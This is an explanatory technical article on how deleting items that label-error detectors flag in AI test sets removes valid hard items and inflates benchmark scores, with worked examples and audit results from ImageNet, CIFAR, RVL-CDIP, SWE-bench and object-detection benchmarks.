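# When automated cleaning of AI test sets removes the hardest valid items

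## Label errors, hard items and how removal changes a score

A test set is a collection of items, such as images, exam questions or programming tasks, that researchers keep out of an AI model's training and then use to measure the model. Each item has an input and a recorded answer, called the answer key. The key may be the label on an image, the right letter in a multiple-choice question, or the software tests that a program must pass. A model's score, or accuracy, is the share of items on which its output matches the key. A benchmark combines one or more test sets with a scoring rule, and a research community adopts it to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes the use of benchmark scores in marketing new models and, increasingly, in regulation.

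Some recorded answers in test sets are wrong, and finding them by hand is slow. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had experts recheck a sample of labels from ImageNet, a widely used photo collection. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image. At that pace, checking all 50,000 images in ImageNet's test set once would take about 930 hours. Maintainers therefore use detectors, which are automatic methods that flag items as probably mislabelled or flawed. Most detectors look for items on which models or human annotators do not give the recorded answer. The easiest next step is to delete whatever the detector flagged.

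A wrong key causes disagreement, but so does a correct key on a difficult or unusual item. Deleting items that cause disagreement can therefore remove the ones models find hardest, which raises scores even if the keys on those items were correct.

### What a detector can confuse

A label error is a key that is wrong under any defensible reading of the item, such as the label "cheetah" on a photograph of a tiger. A valid hard item has a correct key that strong models often miss. Northcutt and colleagues show several valid hard items whose labels their software flagged but human reviewers upheld. One unusual picture is cropped so tightly that only part of an antique sewing machine is visible. Another shows an airplane from the pilot's seat, with the runway ahead and a bit of the nose in view.

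An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, includes an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam collection MMLU. The question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer in the key is "zero", while "does not change", an option written by a language model, counts as wrong. Other models split between the two, and those that choose "does not change" lose the point. When annotators disagree and each has a valid reason for their label, researchers call this human label variation.

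Other classifications are wider. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also includes faulty grading and items that depend on a skill other than the one the test is meant to measure. In programming tasks, faulty grading and a wrong answer key are almost the same error, because the tests that grade the code are the answer key.

The same signal marks all of these items because a detector has the input, the recorded label and a model's predicted probabilities, but not the true answer. Northcutt and colleagues ranked items by the probability that a classifier gave to the recorded label, minus the highest probability that it gave to any other class. Suppose that the classifier gives 0.02 to "cheetah" and 0.90 to "tiger" for the tiger wrongly labelled "cheetah", and 0.02 to "airliner" and 0.90 to another class for the view from the cockpit. Both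 items score −0.88, although the annotator was wrong about the first and the classifier was wrong about the second. An ambiguous item will often score nearer zero, since the probability is split between two answers, but it can score just as low if the model gives most of the probability to the unrecorded answer.

This ranking was the last step of a detector called confident learning, which compares a classifier's predicted probabilities with the recorded labels, using one threshold per class. Across the ten test sets in that study, human reviewers confirmed on average only about half of its flags. A disagreement filter is cruder. It removes every item on which annotators, or models, do not agree enough. A failure screen also compares model predictions with recorded labels, but it keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong, to build a hard test set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*,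 found that strict failure screens behave much like label-error detectors, except that the builders keep the flagged items.

Changing the statistic is not enough on its own to separate hard items from mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks prediction entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, while the model trains on medical images. Entropy falls steadily for correctly labelled pictures of moles but stays high for mislabelled ones. However, some correctly labelled images are hard to learn, and entropy alone could not reliably separate them from the mislabelled ones, so the method needs a second signal. Polling more models helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and models trained on similar data tend to get similar items wrong.

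A detector's precision is the share of flagged items that are truly wrong, and its recall is the share of truly wrong items that it flags. A detector with high recall can still do harm if it also flags valid hard items and somebody deletes every flagged item.

### Deleting, correcting, or accepting several answers

Deleting an item takes little work because nobody has to establish the right answer, but it also leaves unknown whether the old answer was wrong. Correcting the key keeps the item in the set, but someone has to know the right answer. For ambiguous items, a maintainer can instead accept several answers, such as both "zero" and "does not change".

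Corrected test sets often combine relabelling with removal. Northcutt and colleagues define corrected accuracy as a model's accuracy after reviewers have replaced wrong labels where they could agree on another one and dropped the item where they could not. On ImageNet, this rule relabelled 1,428 images and dropped 1,488, including 597 in which most reviewers saw both the recorded object and the one the software had suggested. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the very difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam, instead keeps undecided items in a separate, documented set. Of 2,500 questions, 668 passed verification, experts repaired and then verified 1,143, and 689 remain marked as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or answer had been faulty.

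Repairs can also go wrong, particularly when a language model makes them. In *BenchMarker*, three models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), the share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. The review still considers paired repairs, which compare the same question before and after the fix, stronger evidence than deletion. The questions left after deletion may differ from the deleted ones in content and difficulty.

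Few benchmarks are set up to accept several answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with one answer. They recommend that benchmarks with subjective labels use metrics that preserve the variation between raters. They also describe a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. On that view, removing the hard items changes which set the sample represents, whereas removing items at random only makes the sample smaller.

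Deleting flagged examples has a good reputation partly because it often works on training data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed flagged examples from training sets with noisy labels and retrained the models. Accuracy on the test data rose in all 22 settings, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than 2 points either way. If the detector had removed too many valid hard examples, the retrained model could have done worse on the test, and the researchers would have noticed. There is no such outside check when the test set itself is cleaned, so a higher score may mean that the answer key is more accurate or that the test is easier.

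### The arithmetic of removal

Let p be a model's accuracy on the valid items, the ones with correct keys. Suppose a detector flags the valid items that the model gets right at a rate f_r, and those that it misses at a rate f_w, and that someone deletes everything flagged. Of the successes, a share 1 − f_r remains. Of the misses, a share 1 − f_w remains. The model's accuracy on the valid items that are left is then

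p(1 − f_r) / (p(1 − f_r) + (1 − p)(1 − f_w))

This is larger than p, so the score rises, whenever f_w is larger than f_r, meaning the detector is more likely to flag a valid item that the model misses than one it gets right. This will usually be true if the detector flags items where its own models disagree with the key and the model being tested resembles them. If the detector flags every item the model misses and none that it gets right, the model scores 100% on what remains.

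The formula is easier to use with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Deleting items multiplies the odds by (1 − f_r)/(1 − f_w), whatever the model's original accuracy.

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong keys. We assume for simplicity that a model always fails those 50. Model A answers 760 of the 950 valid items correctly, so its score is 76.0% and its true accuracy, on the valid items alone, is 80.0%. The detector flags 105 items, and the maintainers delete them all.

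| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Valid items that model A gets right | 760 | 5 | 755 |
| Valid items that model A misses | 190 | 60 | 130 |
| All items | 1,000 | 105 | 895 |

The detector's recall is 80%, but its precision is only 38%. Model A now scores 755 out of 895, or 84.4%. The old score was 4 points too low, and the new one is 4.4 points too high. If the maintainers had deleted only the 40 flagged items with wrong keys, the score would have been 760 out of 960, or 79.2%. So 3.2 points of the rise come from removing errors, and the other 5.2 come from removing valid items, nearly all of which the model had answered incorrectly.

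In the formula, f_r is 5/760, or 0.7%, and f_w is 60/190, or 31.6%. The odds of a correct answer on valid items rise from 4 to about 5.8, an accuracy of 85.3%. The ten wrong keys that the detector missed lower the reported score to 84.4%. With the same two rates, a model at 50% on the valid items would gain 9.2 points on them, and a model at 95% would gain 1.5.

Model B also gets 760 of the 950 valid items right, but its misses are unrelated to the flags. It had correctly answered 52 (80%) of the 65 valid items that the maintainers deleted, so it keeps 708 correct answers out of 895 items and scores 79.1%. The two models were equally good, but after cleaning their scores differ by 5.3 points. This could easily happen if the detector runs on model A, or on a close relative of it, and model B comes from a different lineage. A significance test would not catch the problem, because the gap comes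 from bias, not noise. The standard error of the difference between two such scores on 895 items is about 1.8 points (if one treats them as independent), so a gap of 5.3 points would appear significant.

Deleting valid items can also shrink a real gap between models. Suppose model C answers 900 of the 950 valid items correctly, including all 65 that the maintainers deleted. Its true lead over model A is 14.7 points. After cleaning, C has 835 correct answers and its lead falls to 8.9 points, because many of the items that C answered correctly and A did not are gone.

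Correcting flagged items instead of removing them avoids most of this, but a person has to judge each one. Suppose reviewers check the same 105 flagged items, fix the 40 wrong keys and restore the 65 valid items. If models A and B each answer 80% of the repaired items correctly, both score 792 out of 1,000, or 79.2%, and remain tied.

### One-sided audits

The example assumed that a wrong key always counts against a model, but a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key and earns an undeserved point. A one-sided audit, which reviews only the items that models fail, cannot find these cases.

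OpenAI published a prominent audit of this sort on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in real open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This is good evidence that faulty tasks caused many of the failures. The audit provides no evidence about the other 362 tasks, where some tests could be so loose that a wrong repair passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some incorrect patches do pass every test the developers wrote.

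Guo measured how much one-sided label correction can matter on ImageNet-Hard, an image set built with a failure screen. About half of its images come from ImageNet and have an independent human relabelling. One way to use the relabelling is to keep the old label and also accept the newly found classes. This cannot lower a model's score, and the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. A stricter way is to accept only the classes that people found in the picture. Under this rule, on the images that contain any ImageNet class, the same model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the confidence interval for that 1-point gain includes zero. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% became correct, but 13% of those previously marked correct became wrong because the model had named objects that were not in the picture.

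Medical statisticians know this problem as discrepant resolution. It arises when a new diagnostic test is compared with an older, imperfect one, and a better test is used to settle only the cases where the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works through an example with 220 people in its guidance on diagnostic tests. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A reference test settles the nine disagreements and shows that the new test was right in eight. If the old results are revised to match the reference test, the apparent agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But when the reference test is applied to everyone, the new test is right for only 212 people, or 96.4%, because in seven of the cases that weren't rechecked, both tests were wrong. The FDA notes that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise the apparent agreement, since the revision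 can only turn disagreements into agreements. Its remedy is to recheck at least some of the cases in which the two tests agree. For an AI test set, that means rechecking a sample of the items that models get right.

Audits that start from a detector's flags can similarly miss problems in the items it didn't flag. The experts who rechecked ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues found a label problem in 41% of the flagged images they reviewed and in 16% of the unflagged ones. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the set, they account for far more of the problem images than flagged ones do. More than half of the unflagged images with a problem were ambiguous rather than strictly mislabeled, because the experts saw both the recorded object and another one.

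### When decisions rest on the score

Errors of a few points matter more when scores inform safety decisions. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its measures for the Model Autonomy category of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks from its models. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company re-examined the tasks to reduce the risk of "underestimating or overestimating performance in important risk categories". Some tasks in the original set were nearly impossible, so models looked less capable than they were. If a decision about safeguards relies on a score that is too low, a model can cross a danger threshold without anyone noticing.

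An overstated score on the same test may instead lead to precautions that the model does not need, or lead a buyer to trust it with work that it cannot do. On a test of safe behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with an attack, a high score is reassuring, so overstating it is the dangerous error. Removing the hardest valid items from such a test removes the requests that the model is least likely to refuse. The FDA gives the same warning about medical devices: "Eliminating the difficult cases produces an overly optimistic picture" of performance in actual use.

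Under the EU AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe, benchmarks are expected to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough, and to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. An inflated score could let an inadequate high-risk system pass its assessment, while a deflated score could exempt a powerful model from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Benchmark maintainers therefore cannot avoid harm by erring in one direction. Flaws in a benchmark can also push scores either up or down. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that some tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a later set of programming tasks, were so strict that they rejected working code, while others were so thin that they accepted incomplete fixes.

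## Confident learning on ten widely used test sets

The audit of ten test sets introduced above used confident learning to detect possible label errors. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang combined earlier ideas into this method, which they released as a free software package called cleanlab. It needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predictions, so it is easy to run on almost any classification test set, but it can check the labels only against those predictions.

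### From probabilities to flags

A classifier may have memorised the label of an item it trained on, even if that label is wrong, so the method needs predictions for items the classifier has not seen. These usually come from cross-validation. The data is split into, for example, four parts, and a classifier trained on three of them predicts the fourth. This is repeated with a different part held out each time, until every item has a prediction.

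Each class j then gets a threshold, t_j, the average probability the classifier gives to class j on items labelled j. If a classifier is confident about nearly every zebra but not about most lizards, the zebra threshold will be high and the lizard threshold low. A probability of 0.6 can then be good evidence for a lizard but poor evidence for a zebra.

The method then builds a table of counts, with recorded labels as rows and likely true labels as columns. An item labelled i is counted in row i, column j if its probability for class j is at least t_j. If several classes reach their thresholds, the one with the highest probability is used, and if none does, the item is left out. Items off the diagonal, where the recorded and likely true labels differ, are suspected errors.

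Because the counts omit some items, the method rescales each row to the actual number of items with that label, then divides everything by the size of the data set. The result estimates the joint distribution, which is the share of all items that carry label i and truly belong to class j. The off-diagonal cells add up to the estimated error rate.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested five rules for choosing which items to prune:

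- flag every item whose most probable class differs from its label;
- flag the items counted off the diagonal, which is the paper's default;
- take the estimated number of errors in each class, and flag that many items with the lowest probability for their own label ("prune by class");
- take the estimated number of errors for each pair of classes, and flag the items with the largest gap between the suspected and the recorded class ("prune by noise rate");
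- flag only the items that both pruning rules select.

Pruning by noise rate is Cleanlab's default, according to its documentation. The audit of ten test sets used another variant, which multiplied the estimated error rate by the number of items and took that many items from the bottom of a single ranking. Items were ranked by the score described earlier (the probability of the recorded label minus the highest other probability).

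### A worked example with one error and two flags

Suppose a test set has ten pictures of cats and dogs. Picture 5 shows a dog that an annotator labelled "cat". Picture 10 shows a hairless dog curled up on a sofa and is correctly labelled "dog".

| Picture | Recorded label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cat | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2. Cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
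| 3. Cat | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | cat |
| 4. Cat | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat |
| 5. Dog with the wrong label | cat | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 6. Dog | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| 7. Dog | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 8. Dog | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 9. Blurred dog | dog | 0.40 | 0.60 | not counted |
| 10. Hairless dog | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |

The threshold for "cat" is the mean of the first five cat probabilities, 0.73. The threshold for "dog" is the mean of the last five dog probabilities, 0.67. Picture 9 reaches neither threshold, so it is left out of the count table. The "cat" row of the table has four likely cats and one likely dog, and the "dog" row has one likely cat and three likely dogs. Rescaling the "dog" row from four items to five gives 1.25 likely cats and 3.75 likely dogs. The cells off the diagonal add up to 2.25 items out of ten, so the method estimates about two errors when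 there is only one.

All five pruning rules flag pictures 5 and 10. The audit ranks picture 10, which is valid, first with a score of −0.90, ahead of picture 5, the real error, at −0.70. The classifier agrees with eight of the ten labels, so it scores 80%. Correcting the label on picture 5 would raise the classifier's score to 90%, while deleting both flagged pictures would raise it to 100%.

### The assumption about label noise

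Confident learning assumes that label noise depends only on an item's true class, so every item in a class has the same probability of being given any particular label. This assumption allows leopards to be mislabelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but it implies that a leopard half hidden in a tree is no more likely to be mislabelled than one in plain view.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds label errors exactly if three conditions hold. The classifier's probabilities may be off for every item, as long as no deviation moves a probability across its class's threshold. No item may reach two thresholds, and each label must be more common on its own class than on any other. The hairless dog violates the first condition. An ideal classifier would give "cat" a probability equal to the small rate at which annotators label dogs as cats, but the one in the example gave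 it 0.95. So the guarantee does not cover a valid item that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

The assumption presupposes that each item has one true class, so ambiguous items violate it. Suppose 900 pictures clearly show bathtubs and annotators label 1% of them "tub", while another 100 could be called either and annotators label half of them "tub". The average rate for the class is 5.9%, which describes neither group. Overlap between two classes also lowers both thresholds, because the classifier is rarely sure of either class. A moderate probability for the other class is then enough to flag an item.

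In ImageNet's training set, confident learning counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles, its most frequent mismatch, and 433 labelled "missile" as projectiles, even though a missile is a projectile. It also counted 437 green lizards as chameleons and 435 chameleons as green lizards, and found confusion between two classes that are both named "maillot". When people checked a random sample of 500 flagged images, 58% had a wrong label, several valid labels or an overlap between classes. The other 42% had none of these problems.

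Text test sets also contain valid hard items. On Amazon product reviews, where the label is the number of stars, the method flagged a one-star review that reads "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The classifier averaged the meanings of individual words, which hides sarcasm, and guessed five stars.

Real labelling mistakes depend on the item. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used a hypothesis test to argue that noise in real data is unlikely to depend on class alone. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) rejected the assumption that noise depends only on class for human labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, although the noise in around 50 classes did look class-dependent. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generated item-dependent noise by degrading images, and the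 resulting labels resembled human disagreement more closely than labels from an earlier simulation did.

Even when the noise fits the assumption, many flags are false. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested the method on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, after switching 20% of the training labels at random according to class. The default rule found 86% to 88% of the switched labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged had been switched. Ordinary test sets have far fewer than 20% of their labels wrong, so flagging even a small share of the correct labels can produce more false flags than true ones.

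### The audit of ten test sets

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten of the most cited data sets in machine learning: six of images, three of text and one of audio. They used the whole data set where no official test set existed. Crowdworkers checked every flagged item in eight of the sets and a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest.

| Data set | Items | Flagged | Checked | Label upheld | Flags confirmed | Estimated errors |
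|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 221 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 1,650 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 1,902 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,524 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 2,500 | 630 | 75% | 10.12% |
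| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 11 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 585 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 1,000 | 268 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 32 | 90% | 1.35% |

The audit's main result is the average of the last column, an error rate of at least 3.3% per test set. On average, 51% of flags were confirmed; the figure was 54% in an earlier preprint.

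Five workers judged each item. They saw it next to clear examples of the recorded class and of the class the software suggested, and chose one of the two, both or neither. A label stood only if at least three of the five chose it, so split votes counted as errors. Workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 confirmed errors in the IMDB set and 32 of the 54 in CIFAR-10. Across the seven sets with full checks and a published breakdown, most workers preferred the suggested label or rejected both labels for 2,555 of 11,813 flagged items, or 22%. The other confirmed errors were split votes or items with two valid labels. Precision was therefore well below 51% by a strict definition of label error.

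The workers were also too ready to accept the software's suggestions. Experts who rechecked a sample of flagged ImageNet images upheld about as many of the original labels as the workers had, but accepted the suggested label for 18% of the images, compared with 25% for the workers. The workers accepted the suggestion "scorpion" for one image labelled "tick", but both labels were wrong because the animal was a camel spider.

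However, the 3.3% figure leaves out unflagged items. Including the experts' findings on those items raises the share of ImageNet images with a label problem from 6% to about 20%.

### What deletion without the check would have discarded

In the eight fully checked sets, the software flagged 12,120 items, and the workers upheld the labels of 7,010. Deleting every flagged item would have removed those valid items along with the 5,110 doubtful ones. If the samples are representative, deletion would also have removed about 1.7 million valid doodles from QuickDraw and 143,000 valid reviews from Amazon Reviews.

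Deleting every flagged image would have damaged CIFAR-100 most, removing 22% of its test images, nearly three quarters of which had labels that the workers upheld. Suppose the predictions of the classifier that produced the flags matched 70% of the recorded labels, leaving 3,000 mismatches. The audit ranks all mismatches at the bottom, so all 2,235 flagged images would be among them. Deleting those images would raise the classifier's score from 70% to 90.1%. Deleting only the 585 that the workers confirmed as label errors would raise it to 74.3%, so the other 15.8 points would come from removing images whose labels the workers had upheld.

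The software's output would not have shown the maintainers how many of its flags were wrong. The audit flagged exactly as many items as the method estimated to be mislabeled. For CIFAR-100, that estimate was 22% of the labels, but the workers confirmed errors in fewer than 6%. Precision ranged from 15% to 90% across the ten sets, and only human review showed which sets had the more accurate flags.

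### Smaller models on corrected labels

The audit also ranked 34 published ImageNet models before and after the labels were corrected. Their ranking hardly changed on the full test set, but it changed greatly on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet-large, which matched the old, wrong labels on these images most often, fell from 1st place to 29th when scored against the new ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first. It gave the corrected label for 82.4% of these images, against 66.3% for NASNet-large.

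Thirteen points of that 16-point gap arise because NASNet-large repeated the old wrong labels more often. It did so for 19.6% of the images, compared with 6.5% for ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the annotators' habitual errors more thoroughly, or that researchers may have tuned newer designs to score well on the flawed labels. The audit does not show which explanation is right.

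To see when this would affect the choice of model, they randomly removed correctly labelled images, which raised the share of test images with corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share reached 9%, compared with 2.9% in the original test set.

The result has several limits. A ResNet-50 classifier selected the 1,428 images by disagreeing with their labels, so they are not a random sample of ImageNet's errors. The new labels are classes that the software had proposed from the same classifier's predictions, so models that resemble it may have an advantage. Not all simple models gained. AlexNet, an early network, came last on the corrected labels, and two very small networks called SqueezeNet stayed near the bottom. The reversal disappears if a model gets credit for having the right class among its top five guesses. The matching result on CIFAR-10 is based on 18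 images. The crossover at 9% depends on the assumption that a test set with more errors would have the same kinds of errors.

Still, the finding is a reason to correct wrong labels rather than delete the images, which can show whether a model recognises the object or has learned the annotators' habits.

### Errors that the classifier learns

Besides flagging valid items, the method can miss most of the errors, as Larson and Leach showed in a large audit from October 2026, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They examined the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents, which holds 400,000 pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies in 16 categories. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote definitions, and seven student volunteers then inspected every page over about two years. They found that 10.5% of all labels were wrong, as were 31% of those in the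 "letter" category.

Larson and Leach ran cleanlab with default settings on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven classifiers, and checked the results against this review. The review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or undecided, while cleanlab estimated 2% to 6%, depending on the classifier. Cleanlab caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels, and 40% to 57% of the labels it flagged were bad. It caught the fewest bad labels when it used LayoutLMv3, the most accurate classifier.

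The errors were missed because they follow a pattern. Of the "letter" pages that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. The training pages contain the same error, so a classifier learns to label such memos as letters, and its prediction matches the wrong label. Similarly, a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" fits no category, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for each of the 54 copies in the test set. Comparing predictions with labels could therefore expose only the 11 copies that had some other label.

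The assumption about noise fails here too. The mistakes in RVL-CDIP depend on what the page looks like, so a classifier can learn them, which it could not do if annotators had mislabelled memos at random. A better classifier learns them better, which is plausibly why LayoutLMv3 found so few.

LayoutLMv3 flagged about 880 pages, more than 40% of which have valid labels. Deleting them all would lower the share of pages with bad labels only from 11.8% to 10.8%. If the model had gotten all of them wrong, deleting them would also raise its score from 94.8% to 96.9%, making the test look much easier when it was only slightly cleaner. Larson and Leach instead corrected the labels and other defects, such as duplicate pages, and retrained 13 models, whose scores rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

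### How detectors differ

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared confident learning with three other detectors on images, texts, tables and time series with artificially switched labels. AUM tracks during training how far the recorded class's score is above or below the highest score of any other class. CINCER uses a similar signal and can send suspicious items to an expert for relabelling. SimiFeat checks whether an item's nearest neighbours have the same label. SimiFeat did best overall, closely followed by CINCER, and confident learning did worst. All four did worse when the label noise depended on the class or the item than when it was spread more evenly.

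One experiment in *AQuA* measures how much false flags harm a classifier. The researchers added no label errors to CIFAR-10's training set. For each detector, they deleted the examples it flagged and trained a classifier on the rest. Without any deletion, the classifier scored 74.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. With three of the detectors, the score fell by at most 1.3 points, but with confident learning it fell to 46.0. Confident learning must have removed many useful examples.

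The comparison probably understates what confident learning can do, because the researchers tuned the models only lightly and the method depends heavily on its classifier. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) notes that such detectors work only if the predicted probabilities for wrong labels differ measurably from those for correct ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* used a modern image model and measured an average precision of 85% for confident learning on noisy training sets, against 94% for the paper's own method. But on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, confident learning still flagged 4.6% of the examples, while the paper's method flagged 1.0%.

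Better-calibrated probabilities, which more closely match how often the model is right, also help. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a detector based on them had higher precision on ImageNet than confident learning at every detection rate. Its precision fell steadily as the researchers loosened the threshold to catch more errors.

Most of these comparisons use artificial errors so that the researchers know exactly which labels are wrong. Having people check the flagged items avoids the need for artificial errors but, as Goswami and colleagues note, cannot measure recall. Measuring recall requires people to review the whole data set.

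### Missing objects in detection benchmarks

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did such a review for object detection, in which a model must find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. They re-annotated images from four benchmarks, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Wrong classes were rare. The main problem was unmarked objects, most of them small, partly hidden or in crowds. The new annotations contain 40% more objects on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 60% more on KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars.

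The researchers then tested three published methods for finding label errors. These methods had done well in earlier tests with artificial errors, but here their precision was 7% to 51% and their recall 14% to 41%, even though the researchers set each threshold to give the best balance of the two. A much simpler method takes every object that a detection model finds but the annotations lack, and ranks these objects by the model's confidence. It had the best balance on all four benchmarks, with a precision of 28% to 57%.

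Adding missing annotations can make a test harder. On COCO, the best model's score fell from 56.9 to 52.1 when the missing objects were included, mainly because models overlooked many of the small ones. The original annotations had left out difficult objects, which inflated scores just as deleting hard items does.

Penquitt and colleagues describe the model rankings as largely stable, but KITTI is an exception. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model, rose from fourth place among six models to first. The previous leader, RT-DETR, had been trained on the original annotations, and its score fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Part of that drop occurred because the new annotations include regions that researchers were supposed to ignore under KITTI's original rules.

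## ImageNet images that every classifier gets wrong

Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as its test set. Guo used their work to sort the images that classifiers get wrong into mislabelled images and hard ones. Guo applied failure screens of different strictness to these images and counted the wrong labels among the images that each screen keeps.

The screens use 103 public classifiers. Sixty-seven are supervised models, trained on ImageNet's labels. Another 22 are image-text models, which match a picture to the class names without training on those labels. The last 14 learned from other images, in some cases billions, before their developers adapted them to ImageNet.

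### Two relabelings of the same images

The older relabeling, ReaL ("reassessed labels"), comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020). Six models proposed classes for each image, and five raters said whether each proposed object was there. For about half of the images, all six models agreed with the original label and the team kept it without showing the image to the raters, so ReaL is partly a one-sided audit.

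*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer one, ReImageNet, for which seven trained annotators labelled every image from scratch. They drew a box around each prominent object from the 1,000 classes. The team found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake. The team identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

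Guo uses ReImageNet as the main ground truth. A label counts as wrong if no boxed object belongs to its class or to a duplicate class (ImageNet has both "laptop" and "notebook computer"). Excluding the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure, 11.1% of labels are wrong. With ReaL as the ground truth, the figure is 15.7%.

The two relabelings differ on 14% of the images. The original label is wrong on 3,008 images according to both, on 2,402 according to ReImageNet alone, and on 4,448 according to ReaL alone. The overall error rate from either source is therefore much more reliable than its assessment of a single image.

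### What strictness does to the mix

Three shares determine how many survivors have wrong labels:

θ = π × c / f

π is the share of all images with a wrong label, f is the share of all images that survive the screen, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and θ is the share of survivors with a wrong label. If a screen kept correctly and wrongly labelled images equally often, c would equal f and θ would equal π. If wrongly labelled images survive more often than images overall, c is larger than f and θ is larger than π.

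The same formula describes a detector that flags the survivors as suspected errors, with precision θ and recall c. The table applies the formula to three screens, counting only images on which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Screen | Images kept (f) | Wrong labels among them (θ) | Share of all wrong labels kept (c) | Share of all correct labels kept |
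|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| Four chosen models fail | 10.8% | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 supervised models fail | 3.7% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

As a screen gets stricter, it loses correct labels faster than wrong ones. Across 462 screens, c is roughly 1.3 × f^0.53, so each halving of f multiplies the share of survivors with wrong labels by about 1.4. Guo fitted this relation to 66 of the supervised models (the 67th finished running too late). When fitted separately for each way of tightening a screen, the relation predicted the results for the two other model families to within 2.4 percentage points on average.

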